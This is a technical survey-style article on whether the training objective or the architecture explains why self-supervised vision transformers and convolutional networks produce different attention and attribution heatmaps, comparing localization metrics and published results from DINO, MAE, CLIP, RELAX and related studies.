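# What supervised and self-supervised image networks attend to, and whether objective or architecture explains the difference

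## The training methods, networks and maps being compared

An image network is a neural network that computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from the pixels of a picture. A later step can use the representation to name the object in the picture or to find similar pictures. Some image networks learn from pictures that people have labeled, while others learn from pictures alone, through a task that a program constructs from the pixels. Researchers draw heatmaps over a picture to see which regions matter in a network's computation, and the two kinds of training often give different heatmaps for the same picture. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) reported that the maps from a transformer trained without labels followed the outlines of objects more clearly than those from label-trained transformers or convolutional networks.

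Their claim is about a label-free objective used with a transformer, so it leaves open how much each contributes. The difference could come from the training objective, which is what the training procedure rewards, or from the architecture, which determines how the network passes information from one part of the picture to another. The two are hard to separate, partly because "self-supervised" covers several objectives and "attend" has several meanings.

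### What each training method rewards

Supervised training usually minimizes a quantity called cross-entropy. The network gives every class $c$ a score $\hat{y}_c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, write the loss for one image as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c t_c \log \frac{\exp(\hat{y}_c)}{\sum_k \exp(\hat{y}_k)},$$

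where $t_c$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other. This loss rewards any feature that makes the correct label more probable relative to the others, whether the feature lies on the object or in the background. Caron and colleagues suspected that such a signal is poor, since a label often reduces everything in a picture to one concept out of a few thousand.

Joint-embedding objectives train a network to produce matching representations of two or more altered views of one image, made by cropping, changing colors or blurring. With this objective alone, a network could score perfectly by returning the same numbers for every image. Researchers call this collapse, and the methods differ largely in how they prevent it.

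Contrastive learning prevents collapse by rewarding representations that distinguish views of the same image from views of other images. Many versions need many other images at once, so they use large training batches or a stored bank of earlier representations. SimCLR and MoCo are the usual examples.

Self-distillation does without distractors. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, two networks of identical architecture process different views. One is the student, which learns by ordinary gradient descent. The other is the teacher, whose parameters follow a slow moving average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. Each network outputs a probability distribution over $K$ dimensions that nobody has assigned a meaning, and the student minimizes the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution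 $P_t$ and its own, $P_s$:

$$\min_{\theta_s} \sum_{x \in \{x_1^g,\, x_2^g\}} \;\; \sum_{x' \in V,\; x' \neq x} H\big(P_t(x), P_s(x')\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -a \log b.$$

Here $V$ is the set of all views. It contains two global views, $x_1^g$ and $x_2^g$, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and several small local views. The teacher receives only the global views, while the student receives all of them. DINO thus trains the student to predict, from a small piece of a picture, what the teacher computes from most of it. Two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the system from collapsing. Centering stops one dimension from dominating, and sharpening stops the distribution from going flat. The loss function is the same cross-entropy as in supervised training, with the teacher's output in place of the label.

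Papers differ in which self-supervised methods they call contrastive. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of six trained transformers, groups DINO with MoCo under contrastive self-supervision, although DINO has no contrastive loss. *Where Did Your Model Learn That?* (Harilal, Rege and colleagues, 2024) separates the types, calling SimCLR contrastive, BYOL (a forerunner of DINO) distillation-based, and Barlow Twins invariance-based. A statement about "contrastive" networks may therefore rest partly on DINO.

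Masked reconstruction hides parts of an image and trains the network to predict them. This rewards a representation that keeps enough information about every region, including the background, to fill in the gaps. The two best-known examples are MAE and BEiT. MAE makes its predictions with a separate decoder, which users discard after training. BEiT decodes within the same transformer, and Walmer and colleagues note that this strongly affects how its later layers behave. The last layers of the two networks are therefore not equivalent, which matters when reading their maps. Hybrids such as iBOT combine masking with self-distillation.

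Image-text training, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example, falls between supervised and self-supervised training. It trains a network to match each image's representation to that of its own caption more closely than to those of other captions. It is contrastive and uses no fixed list of classes, but the captions add information from outside the image, much of it written by people. Walmer and colleagues count CLIP as explicit supervision. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, plot OpenCLIP, an openly released version, as a separate family alongside five self-supervised ones. Either classification is reasonable, but a study's conclusions about "supervised" networks can depend on which one it uses.

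### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so each unit in an early layer depends on a small neighborhood of pixels. Later layers combine neighboring outputs, so the region that can affect a unit grows with depth. ResNet-50, with about 23 million parameters, is the common reference model. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes three properties that convolution builds into every layer: locality, a two-dimensional neighborhood structure, and translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output with it.

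Their own architecture, the vision transformer, has much less of this built in. It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224, this makes 196 patches (a 14 by 14 grid) when $P = 16$ and 784 when $P = 8$. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, adds a learned code for its position, and puts an extra token, the CLS token, in front. ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches; B, L and H stand for base, large and huge.

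Tokens exchange information through attention, for which vision transformers use the formula of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the work that introduced the transformer. From each token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight with which a token with query $q$ draws on token $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\!\big(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\big)},$$

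where $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the products from growing so large that the softmax has almost no gradient. A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel with different learned projections, and each run is a head. ViT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads. If one takes the weights of the CLS token on the 196 patches and lays them out as a grid, one has an attention map, and a ViT-B/16 provides 144 of them for every picture.

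In a convolutional network, a unit can draw on distant parts of the image only after many layers. In a vision transformer, any token can draw on any other from the first layer, and training determines which ones do. The training objective can therefore have more influence over where a transformer's information comes from, which is one reason to expect objective and architecture to interact.

The role of the CLS token depends on the training objective. In a supervised transformer, the classifier takes the CLS token as input. DINO also applies its loss to this token, through a small output network, but without labels. In masked reconstruction methods such as MAE, the task is to predict patches, so the token can be just a placeholder, although Walmer and colleagues found that it can still hold meaningful information. Comparing CLS attention between DINO and MAE therefore means comparing a token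 that the loss trains directly with one that it may not.

### Three meanings of "attend"

In the most literal sense, what a network attends to is given by its attention weights. Only networks with attention layers have these weights, with a separate set for each layer and head. A large weight shows that a token took much of its input from a patch at that step, but the patch may still have had little effect on the result, because its value vector may be small and because each layer adds the new information to the token's previous state rather than replacing it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of heatmap methods by Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), lists among the recurring problems of transformer explanations that attention alone is not an explanation.

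A second meaning is influence on the representation, or how much the network's output vector would change if a region of the image changed. One can estimate it by hiding or altering the region and measuring the change in the vector, which requires neither attention layers nor a class score. Influence maps show this effect for regions of the input image. They differ from influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example shaped a network and which Harilal and colleagues extended to label-free training.

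The third meaning is evidence for a class. An attribution method takes one output, say the score for "horse", and divides the responsibility for it among the regions of the image. In the common form that Eshghi and colleagues give, the map for class $c$ is

$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

where $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map inside the network, $\alpha_k^c$ its importance for the class, and $h$ usually a function that sets negative values to zero. Most methods of this family differ in how they estimate $\alpha_k^c$.

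A self-supervised network has no output for a class such as "horse", so Gairola and colleagues freeze the network, train a small classifier, called a probe, on its representation, and apply the attribution method to the probe's predictions. With a linear probe, the class score is a weighted sum of the network's features, so for many methods the map is also a weighted sum of the maps of individual features. Because the probe learns these weights from labels, the map reflects the probe as well as the frozen network.

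Under these different meanings, a network can attend to different parts of the same picture. If it identifies a seabird partly from the surrounding water, its attention weights may peak on the bird while an attribution map for the class correctly marks the water.

### Scores for how far a map falls on the object

To compare thousands of maps, researchers reduce each to a number with the help of annotated boxes or outlines.

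Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard score, is the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover together. An attention map has no sharp border, so researchers must first turn it into a mask. Caron and colleagues keep the most-attended patches that together hold 60% of the attention and compare this mask with the annotated object. Walmer and colleagues use the same threshold. Both report the score of the best head, but Walmer and colleagues do so separately for each layer.

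Attention mass in a box is the share of the total weight that falls inside the object's bounding box. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside a box. Rammohan and colleagues report both for the last layer, after averaging over all heads.

Gairola and colleagues score attribution maps in two ways, both of which work like attention mass but count positive attributions instead of attention weights. In the grid pointing game, they join images of different classes into one grid, compute the attribution map for one class, and measure the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell. With four images in the grid, an evenly spread map would score 25%. The energy pointing game uses ordinary photographs and measures the share that falls inside the class's bounding box. The grid game tests whether a map is specific to a class, because every cell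 holds an object. A map that marked every foreground object would score badly on the grid but could score very well on photographs with a single object.

These scores can differ widely for the same attention map. For example, if an image has four patches with attention 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the object covers the last three, the attention mass on the object is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. The image still counts as a miss because the highest value is on the first patch, which is background, so a set of such images would have a hit rate of zero. For intersection over union, the smallest mask that holds at least 60% of the attention consists of the first two patches. The mask and the object share one patch and together cover all four, so the score is 0.25.

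The object fills three quarters of the image, so perfectly even attention would have put a mass of 0.75 on it, more than the actual 0.6. *Encoded but Unused* (2026), a study of errors in vision-language models, corrects for this with *attention density*, which divides the attention inside and outside the object by the size of each region. In the example, the density is 0.2 per patch on the object and 0.4 on the background, so the map favors the background. Raw mass tends to increase with box size, so it cannot be compared between data sets whose objects differ in size.

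For published networks too, whether two models localize equally well depends on the score. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, Rammohan and colleagues measured nearly equal attention mass for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (0.480) and MAE ViT-B/16 (0.474), but the hit rate was 0.166 for OpenCLIP and 0.879 for MAE. Both networks left about half of their attention outside the box, but the peak of the map lay on the bird in most pictures for MAE and in few for OpenCLIP.

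None of these numbers measures whether a map is faithful, meaning that the marked regions drive the network's output. Eshghi and colleagues point to tests that do, such as deletion, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. The map that marks the water around the seabird would pass such a test but get a poor localization score.

### The comparison as a two-by-two design

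With these terms one can state the question exactly. Let $Y$ be any of the scores above. Train architecture A with labels ($Y_{L,A}$) and without ($Y_{U,A}$), and do the same for architecture B. The objective effect in architecture A is $Y_{U,A} - Y_{L,A}$. The architecture effect under labels is $Y_{L,B} - Y_{L,A}$. The interaction is the amount by which the objective effect changes from one architecture to the other:

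$$(Y_{U,B} - Y_{L,B}) - (Y_{U,A} - Y_{L,A}).$$

If the interaction is large, how much the objective matters depends on the network. Comparing only a label-trained convolutional network with a label-free transformer gives $Y_{U,B} - Y_{L,A}$, which is the sum of the objective effect in A, the architecture effect under labels and the interaction. The three can't be separated using that comparison alone.

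Caron and colleagues report results for such a design, though for classification accuracy rather than maps. They chose ResNet-50 and ViT-S because they are close in parameters (23 and 21 million), speed and supervised accuracy. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. DINO has two accuracy figures, one from a linear probe and one from a nearest-neighbor vote, which assigns a picture the most common label among the stored pictures closest to it.

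| Training and readout | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | Architecture effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.3 | 79.8 | +0.5 |
| DINO, linear probe | 75.3 | 77.0 | +1.7 |
| DINO, nearest-neighbor vote | 67.5 | 74.5 | +7.0 |

The interaction is 1.2 points with the linear probe and 6.5 points with the vote. Caron and colleagues list the same supervised figures under both readouts, so the 6.5-point figure is rough. Even so, these two reasonable readouts of the same frozen networks give very different estimates of how much the transformer gains from training without labels.

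Standard convolutional networks have no attention weights, so a study based on attention maps can compare objectives within transformers but can't compare transformers with convolutional networks. Influence maps can be computed for all four combinations of objective and architecture, and so can attribution maps if every network gets the same kind of probe. Training without labels also needs to be split into more than one category, since self-distillation and masked reconstruction may affect a network differently.

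*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compares two architectures, each trained in two ways, and selects networks of similar accuracy within each kind of training. It leaves out self-supervised networks because they behaved much like supervised ones in preliminary tests. The paper suggests this may be because those networks had gone through supervised fine-tuning on ImageNet. When fine-tuning with labels has adjusted the whole network, comparing it with a supervised network no longer isolates the effect of the self-supervised objective.

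### What else can differ

Few published networks differ only in objective or only in architecture. A survey of ready-made networks leaves all their other differences in place. A matched comparison keeps some of those other factors the same, and an intervention changes one component and retrains the network. Five factors need checking in all three kinds of study.

The training recipe consists of augmentation, training length and optimizer. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* notes that transformers usually get more advanced recipes than convolutional networks, which puts convolutional networks at a disadvantage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that schedule, optimizer and weight decay can affect comparisons of training efficiency between architectures. The line between recipe and objective is not always clear. DINO's small local crops can be called augmentation, but they are also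 part of the objective, because the loss is a sum over them. When Caron and colleagues removed these crops and changed nothing else, nearest-neighbor accuracy fell from 72.8% to 67.9%. A supervised network trained without such crops therefore differs from DINO in both recipe and objective.

Training data can reverse a comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that large vision transformers did worse than ResNets when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when trained on much larger collections. Walmer and colleagues compare several networks, including a supervised one first trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k and DINO, which Caron and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone.

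Model size varies more than any other factor. Rammohan and colleagues examined the DINOv3 family, which ranges from 21 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models also have more layers and attention heads. The last layer is the 12th in ViT-Base and the 32nd in ViT-Huge, and the two may not perform comparable functions.

Patch size sets the resolution of the map, so a grid of 784 cells can follow finer outlines than a grid of 196. Patch size often varies with model size. The base and large versions of MAE use 16-pixel patches and the huge version uses 14-pixel ones, so comparing the huge version with either of the others changes both patch size and model size.

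The last factor, readout, covers every choice between the trained network and the final number: the layer, the treatment of heads, the threshold, the probe and the score. Reporting the best head favors networks with many heads, whereas averaging can hide one sharp head among several diffuse ones. Some transformers also have register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image. On Waterbirds, Rammohan and colleagues found that 55% of the CLS token's attention in the last layer of the largest DINOv2 model with registers went to the registers and 40% to the image patches. A heatmap of that layer can show only the 40% that went to patches.

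## Influence maps of convolutional networks

ResNet-50 has no attention weights, so researchers comparing training objectives on it have to map how much each part of an image influences the representation or counts as evidence for a class. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups drew such maps for ResNets trained with and without labels. They disagreed about which training gives maps that fall more on objects, partly because they drew the maps differently.

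### Drawing a map without a class score

A gradient map holds the derivative of one output with respect to each pixel. In a classifier, that output is normally a class score, but a self-supervised ResNet-50 returns 2,048 numbers without assigned meanings. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that there is no principled way to pick one of them to explain.

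Occlusion maps show how much a network's representation changes when part of the image is hidden. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) measured this change as the distance between the representations of the intact and the covered image. It slid a 10-by-10-pixel mask over the image and gave each pixel the average distance over the 100 mask positions that covered it. It also divided the distance by the scale of the original features, since otherwise a network with larger feature values would look more sensitive. The mask covers only 0.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. If either wing of an aircraft is enough for the network, covering a small piece of one wing changes the representation little, and the map will understate the importance of both.

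Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, hide many regions at once. Their method draws random masks on a coarse 7 by 7 grid, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the picture and compares the representation $h$ of the full picture with the representation $\bar h_n$ under mask $n$. The importance of pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\bar R_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(h, \bar h_n)\, M_{ij}(n),$$

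where $M_{ij}(n)$ runs from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible) and $s$ is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to keep its direction whenever the pixel is visible. The paper also derives how many masks keep the error of one pixel's score below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, namely $N \ge -\ln(\delta/2)/(2t^2)$. For the 3,000 masks in its experiments this gives an error of about 0.03 at 99% probability. The paper itself states 0.01, which by the same formula would take about 26,500 masks. The bound covers the worst case, and the scores varied little over three runs.

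Crabbé and van der Schaar instead build a single number out of the whole representation. They start from a classifier and propose to explain all of its class scores together, each weighted by its predicted probability. For attribution methods that are linear in the function they explain, one can do this in a single pass, by explaining the weighted sum. The same construction works when the outputs are not probabilities. One fixes the representation $f(x)$ of the picture in question and explains the function

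$$g_x(x') = \langle f(x), f(x') \rangle,$$

the inner product of that fixed vector with the representation of a variable picture $x'$, evaluated at $x' = x$. Neurons that are silent for $x$ drop out of the sum, and strongly active ones count most. If the underlying method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the output it explains minus a constant baseline, the label-free scores add up to the squared length of $f(x)$ minus a baseline.

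Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested whether such maps are faithful, again without labels. They masked the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the representation moved. Masking these pixels moved the representation much further than masking random pixels did in a SimCLR network with a small ResNet, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They found the same for two autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input.

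A simpler option is to look at where the last convolutional layer is active. In Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, the map is the plain average of the $K$ feature maps in that layer,

$$\bar A_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k_{ij},$$

rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and enlarged to the size of the picture. For ResNet-50 this means averaging 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells, which takes one forward pass. In the general formula for class activation maps, it amounts to giving every feature map the same importance $\alpha_k$. The inner product would give different weights at the same layer. ResNet-50 computes each entry $h_k$ of its representation as the average of feature map $k$, so input times gradient gives map $k$ a weight proportional to $h_k$.

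Activation averaging shows where the last layer is active, which is related to influence but not the same. A cell in the 7 by 7 grid can respond to pixels far outside the matching square of the picture, so some of the activity in a bright cell over the bird may come from the water next to the bird.

Finally, a self-supervised network can be given a class to explain, taken from the artificial task on which it trained. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021) does this for networks such as SeLa, which learns to predict cluster numbers that an algorithm has assigned to the images. To isolate what is particular to an image, the method finds the image with the closest representation, subtracts that representation, and selects the cluster that scores highest for the difference. It then propagates this cluster's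 score back through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. It uses these shares to split the layer's activations and gradients into a foreground and a background pattern, adds the foreground part to the shares, and shifts all values so that their total stays constant.

The neighbor step slightly improved scores in a test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and measures how well the prediction holds up. The score rose from 36.9 to 37.8 for SeLa and from 37.0 to 38.1 for SCAN, another clustering-based method. A label-trained network scored 42.4, but the gap is hard to attribute to the objective because the networks predict different sets of classes, and the classes in some sets may be easier to confuse. The approach also requires a network with a classifier for its own training task, which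 SimCLR and BYOL lack.

### One small network, three different maps

The choice of method matters even for a network that one can check by hand. Take three inputs and two outputs,

$$f(x) = (2x_1 + x_2,\; x_2 + 2x_3),$$

at the point $x = (1,1,1)$, where $f(x) = (3,3)$. Let setting an input to zero stand for covering it. Without $x_1$ the output is $(1,3)$, at distance 2 from $(3,3)$. Without $x_2$ it is $(2,2)$, at distance $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Without $x_3$ it is $(3,1)$, again at distance 2. By occlusion, the middle input matters least.

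The inner product for the same network is

$$g_x(x') = 3(2x'_1 + x'_2) + 3(x'_2 + 2x'_3) = 6x'_1 + 6x'_2 + 6x'_3.$$

Its gradient is 6 for every input. Every input equals 1, so input times gradient is also 6, and the middle input matters as much as the others here. The scores add up to 18, the squared length of $(3,3)$, as completeness requires.

To apply RELAX, we show or hide each input with probability one half and average over all eight masks. If only $x_2$ is visible, the output is $(1,1)$, which points the same way as $(3,3)$, so the cosine similarity is 1. If only $x_1$ is visible, the output is $(2,0)$ and the similarity falls to 0.71. Averaged over all the masks, the middle input scores slightly higher than the others.

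| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Rank of the middle input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with feature distance | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | last |
| Input times gradient of the inner product | 6 | 6 | 6 | tied |
| RELAX with all eight masks | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.45 | first |

All three measures are correct. Removing $x_1$ changes the output by 2 in one coordinate, while removing $x_2$ changes it by 1 in both. The distance measures the full length of the change, which is greater for $x_1$. The inner product measures only the part of the change that lies along $(3,3)$, which is the same for both. Cosine similarity measures only changes of direction. In an image network where the object mostly determines the direction of the representation and the background mostly determines its length, occlusion with distance could therefore highlight the background while RELAX highlighted the object.

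The three methods do share a useful property. Multiplying the second output by −1 changes neither the information in the representation nor any of the three maps. It does change a map that averages the gradients of all outputs, which Wickstrøm and colleagues use as a baseline, from $(1,1,1)$ to $(1,0,-1)$. Activation averaging also depends on how the network happens to arrange its information among the channels.

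### Comparisons on ResNet-50

Ericsson and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They downloaded one supervised and 13 self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. The architecture and data were the same, but the training recipes differed. The supervised network had trained for 120 epochs (passes through the data) and the others for 200 to 1,000, mostly with stronger color changes to the training images.

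In the best-known example from Ericsson and colleagues, a picture of an aircraft, the supervised network's map lies mainly on the sky and the self-supervised networks' maps on the aircraft. They take this to explain why the supervised network did poorly at telling aircraft models apart. But the evidence is qualitative and consists of one picture, from a display with one picture for each of 15 data sets.

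Their own accuracy figures also fit the explanation badly. With a linear probe on frozen features, the supervised network reached 43.6% on the aircraft data, well below the best self-supervised result of 54.5% but above eight of the 13 self-supervised networks. A second test, also on frozen features, used five aircraft classes with 20 examples of each and assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average representation. The supervised network came first with 68.9%, against 62.7% for the best of the others. If the supervised network mostly ignored the aircraft, it should not have won this test.

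Ericsson and colleagues give numbers for the wider claim that supervised networks respond to smaller regions. They computed the percentage of each map that lies above the map's mean, which they called attentive diffusion. The supervised network scored 43.9, and the self-supervised networks averaged 46.7. The self-supervised scores ranged from 41.4 for PCL-v1 to 49.5 for SwAV, and both of these networks learn by clustering. PCL-v1 and InfoMin had more concentrated maps than the supervised network, and a third self-supervised network scored about the same as it.

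The average gap is about three points, while the self-supervised networks differ from one another by up to eight. Changes to the training recipe can produce gaps of similar size. The first and second versions of MoCo share a contrastive objective, but the second trained four times as long and added blurring and an extra output network. Its diffusion was 45.4, compared with 47.9 for the first. Because the comparison includes only one supervised network, we can't tell how much its score would change with another recipe or random start.

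Diffusion also does not measure location. A map that evenly covers a patch of sky gets the same score as one that evenly covers an aircraft of the same size. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that wider attention helps a network transfer to new recognition tasks, and they report a correlation of 0.38 between diffusion and average linear-probe accuracy. With only 14 networks, this correlation is not significant at the 5% level, which would require a value above about 0.53.

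Two later studies, by Wickstrøm et al. and by Karjauv and Albayrak, measured where influence falls in the image and ranked the networks in opposite orders. Both took SimCLR and SwAV networks from one public library and a supervised ResNet-50 from another, and tested them on photographs from PASCAL VOC, in which objects are annotated. The table gives two of their scores in percent. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where k is the number of pixels in the object.

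| Map | Score | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAX (Wickstrøm and colleagues) | Hit rate | 72.6 | 68.7 | 67.8 |
| | Relevance rank | 56.4 | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| Average gradient (Wickstrøm and colleagues) | Hit rate | 67.1 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| | Relevance rank | 46.8 | 41.2 | 40.9 |
| Activation average (Karjauv and Albayrak) | Hit rate | 91.2 | 94.7 | 93.6 |
| | Relevance rank | 53.9 | 58.7 | 61.1 |

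The supervised network localizes best with RELAX and with gradients, but worst with activation averaging, partly because the studies used different pictures. Wickstrøm and colleagues sampled 1,000 pictures from the 2007 edition and merged all annotated objects in each picture into one region. Karjauv and Albayrak used 753 pictures from the 2012 edition, each containing only one class of object.

The second study allows a cleaner test of the mapping method, because Karjauv and Albayrak also ran RELAX on their own pictures for the two self-supervised networks. On relevance rank accuracy, SimCLR scored higher than SwAV with RELAX (54.6 to 46.4) but lower with activation averaging on the same pictures (58.7 to 61.1). The order flipped in the same way on a second set of more than 11,000 ImageNet pictures. So the choice of map alone can reverse which of two networks looks more object-centered,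 and it may well have reversed comparisons with the supervised network too.

The RELAX and gradient results are more direct evidence of influence than activation averaging, which does not measure what happens when part of the picture changes. They favor the supervised network, but the RELAX margins are small, at two to five points on PASCAL VOC and less than two on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. Wickstrøm and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of the RELAX maps, and there the ranking was reversed, with SwAV at 21.3, SimCLR at 20.2 and the supervised network at 18.3. That test used a separate classifier, AlexNet, so it shows whether the marked pixels matter to AlexNet and only indirectly whether they matter to the network that produced the map.

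RELAX maps suggest a difference among self-supervised methods. In a photograph of two birds, the maps for the supervised network and SwAV covered both birds, while the SimCLR map mostly left out the less conspicuous one in the background. A photograph of elephants gave a similar result. From a few examples, Wickstrøm and colleagues conjecture that SwAV takes in more regions because it matches views to learned prototypes, and different parts of a picture can match different prototypes. The wider coverage agrees with Ericsson and colleagues' figures, in which SwAV had the most diffuse maps of all.

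Tendle and Hasan (2021), in *A Study of the Generalizability of Self-Supervised Representations*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion about focus. They fine-tuned one supervised and several self-supervised ImageNet networks on new classification tasks, including one that used photographs of wild animals taken by motion-triggered cameras, and examined attributions at the last convolutional layer. They concluded that the self-supervised networks focused more sharply and were better at finding the pixels that distinguish the classes. They argue that this is why those networks performed better when only the animal, the background or the lighting changed. The two groups performed about equally well when the whole picture was shifted, rotated or flipped.

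Tendle and Hasan's finding of "sharper" maps and Ericsson and colleagues' finding of "more diffuse" ones can both be true, because the maps measure different things. Ericsson and colleagues mapped the whole representation of frozen networks. Tendle and Hasan mapped the basis for classifiers' predictions after further training with labels, so their result concerns what self-supervised training contributes as a starting point.

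### How similar are maps from different tasks?

Two networks can get equal localization scores from quite different maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore compared maps pixel by pixel. They trained three autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. One learned to reproduce the digit, one to remove noise from it, and one to fill in missing parts. They also trained a classifier with labels. They then drew inner-product maps for all four networks on the same test digits and computed the correlation between the maps of each pair of networks.

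| | Reconstruction | Denoising | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.39 | | |
| Inpainting | 0.31 | 0.32 | |
| Classification with labels | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The label-trained network's maps resemble those of the autoencoders at least as much as the autoencoders' maps resemble one another. In this small setting, switching between label-free tasks changed the map about as much as introducing labels did. This result and the spread in Ericsson and colleagues' diffusion figures are both reasons to be careful with any average over "self-supervised" networks.

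It is harder to judge how low these correlations are. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that the places where two people look in a picture typically correlate to a similar degree. A more direct comparison would be between two networks trained on the same task from different random weights, but the experiment doesn't include such a pair. If their maps also correlated at about 0.4, the task would explain little of the disagreement. The experiment also uses digits on an empty background, so maps can correlate simply because both lie on the strokes, and the results can't show whether a task shifts attention between an object and its surroundings.

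### Contrastive training and the background

Two studies from 2020 and 2021 argued that contrastive networks often rely on the background because of how the objective uses crops. A contrastive loss rewards the network for encoding whatever two crops of a picture have in common and other pictures lack. When a photograph shows one large object in the middle, as many in ImageNet do, two random crops usually share part of the object. But in a street scene, one crop may show a bicycle and the other a shop window, and they may share only the pavement and the light.

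*CASTing Your Model* (Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by training on crops that overlap the salient parts of a picture, which a separate program finds without labels. It also added a penalty when a gradient-based map of the match between two crops fell outside those parts. Networks trained this way on crowded scenes transferred better to other tasks and depended less on backgrounds than networks trained with the unmodified contrastive method.

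Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021) introduced ContraCAM in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*. It applies class activation mapping to the contrastive score, which measures how well a picture matches its own altered view compared with other pictures. It therefore also works without a class. They used the network's own maps to crop around single objects and to place objects on new backgrounds during further training, which again reduced the dependence on context.

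These studies can be reconciled with Ericsson and colleagues' aircraft picture. All 14 networks in that comparison were trained on ImageNet, where crops of the same image tend to show the same object, whereas the problem Selvaraju and colleagues describe is worst in scenes with many objects. What a contrastive network responds to would then depend on the training images and the cropping as much as on the loss. Neither study shows that training with labels is less prone to this problem, since cross-entropy can also reward background features.

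### Maps of untrained networks

These comparisons all assume that a map reflects what the network has learned. One can check this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and redrawing the map. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any pattern that remains must come from the architecture, the image or the mapping method.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this control for classifiers. The weights were randomized layer by layer, starting at the output, to see whether the map changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a widely used form of class activation mapping, changed clearly. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, still produced much the same outline of the object when the upper layers were random. Such a map works much like an edge detector, so comparing two training objectives with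 it would reveal little about either. Gur and colleagues attribute these failures to what they call saliency bias, in which strongly active features dominate the map regardless of the class being explained. Their method is designed to correct for this bias.

In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) summed the feature maps in the last layer of an untrained convolutional network and found that the sum was often highest on the main object. They suggest this happens because backgrounds tend to be plainer than objects. The network sets negative values to zero after most of its layers, which is more likely to make plain regions lose their activation. Objects with more texture stay active, even though the filters are random.

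Activation averaging is equivalent, up to scaling, to summing feature maps. An untrained ResNet-50 might therefore get a respectable score in Karjauv and Albayrak's test, but their tables do not include one. Its score would be subtracted from those of both the supervised network and SimCLR, so it would not change the difference between them, but it would change how that difference should be interpreted. On relevance rank accuracy, the supervised network scored 53.9 and SimCLR scored 58.7. If an untrained network scored 50, training without labels would have added more than twice as much as training with labels (8.7 points against 3.9). If it scored 30, the two kinds of training would have added similar amounts (28.7 and 23.9 points).

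Between architectures the baseline no longer cancels. Write $Y_{R,A}$ and $Y_{R,B}$ for the scores of architectures A and B with random weights. The architecture effect under labels then has two parts:

$$Y_{L,B} - Y_{L,A} = (Y_{R,B} - Y_{R,A}) + \big[(Y_{L,B} - Y_{R,B}) - (Y_{L,A} - Y_{R,A})\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference before training, and the second is the difference in what training adds. A convolutional network may start with an advantage on pictures of textured objects against plain backgrounds, and comparing only trained networks would wrongly attribute that advantage to training.

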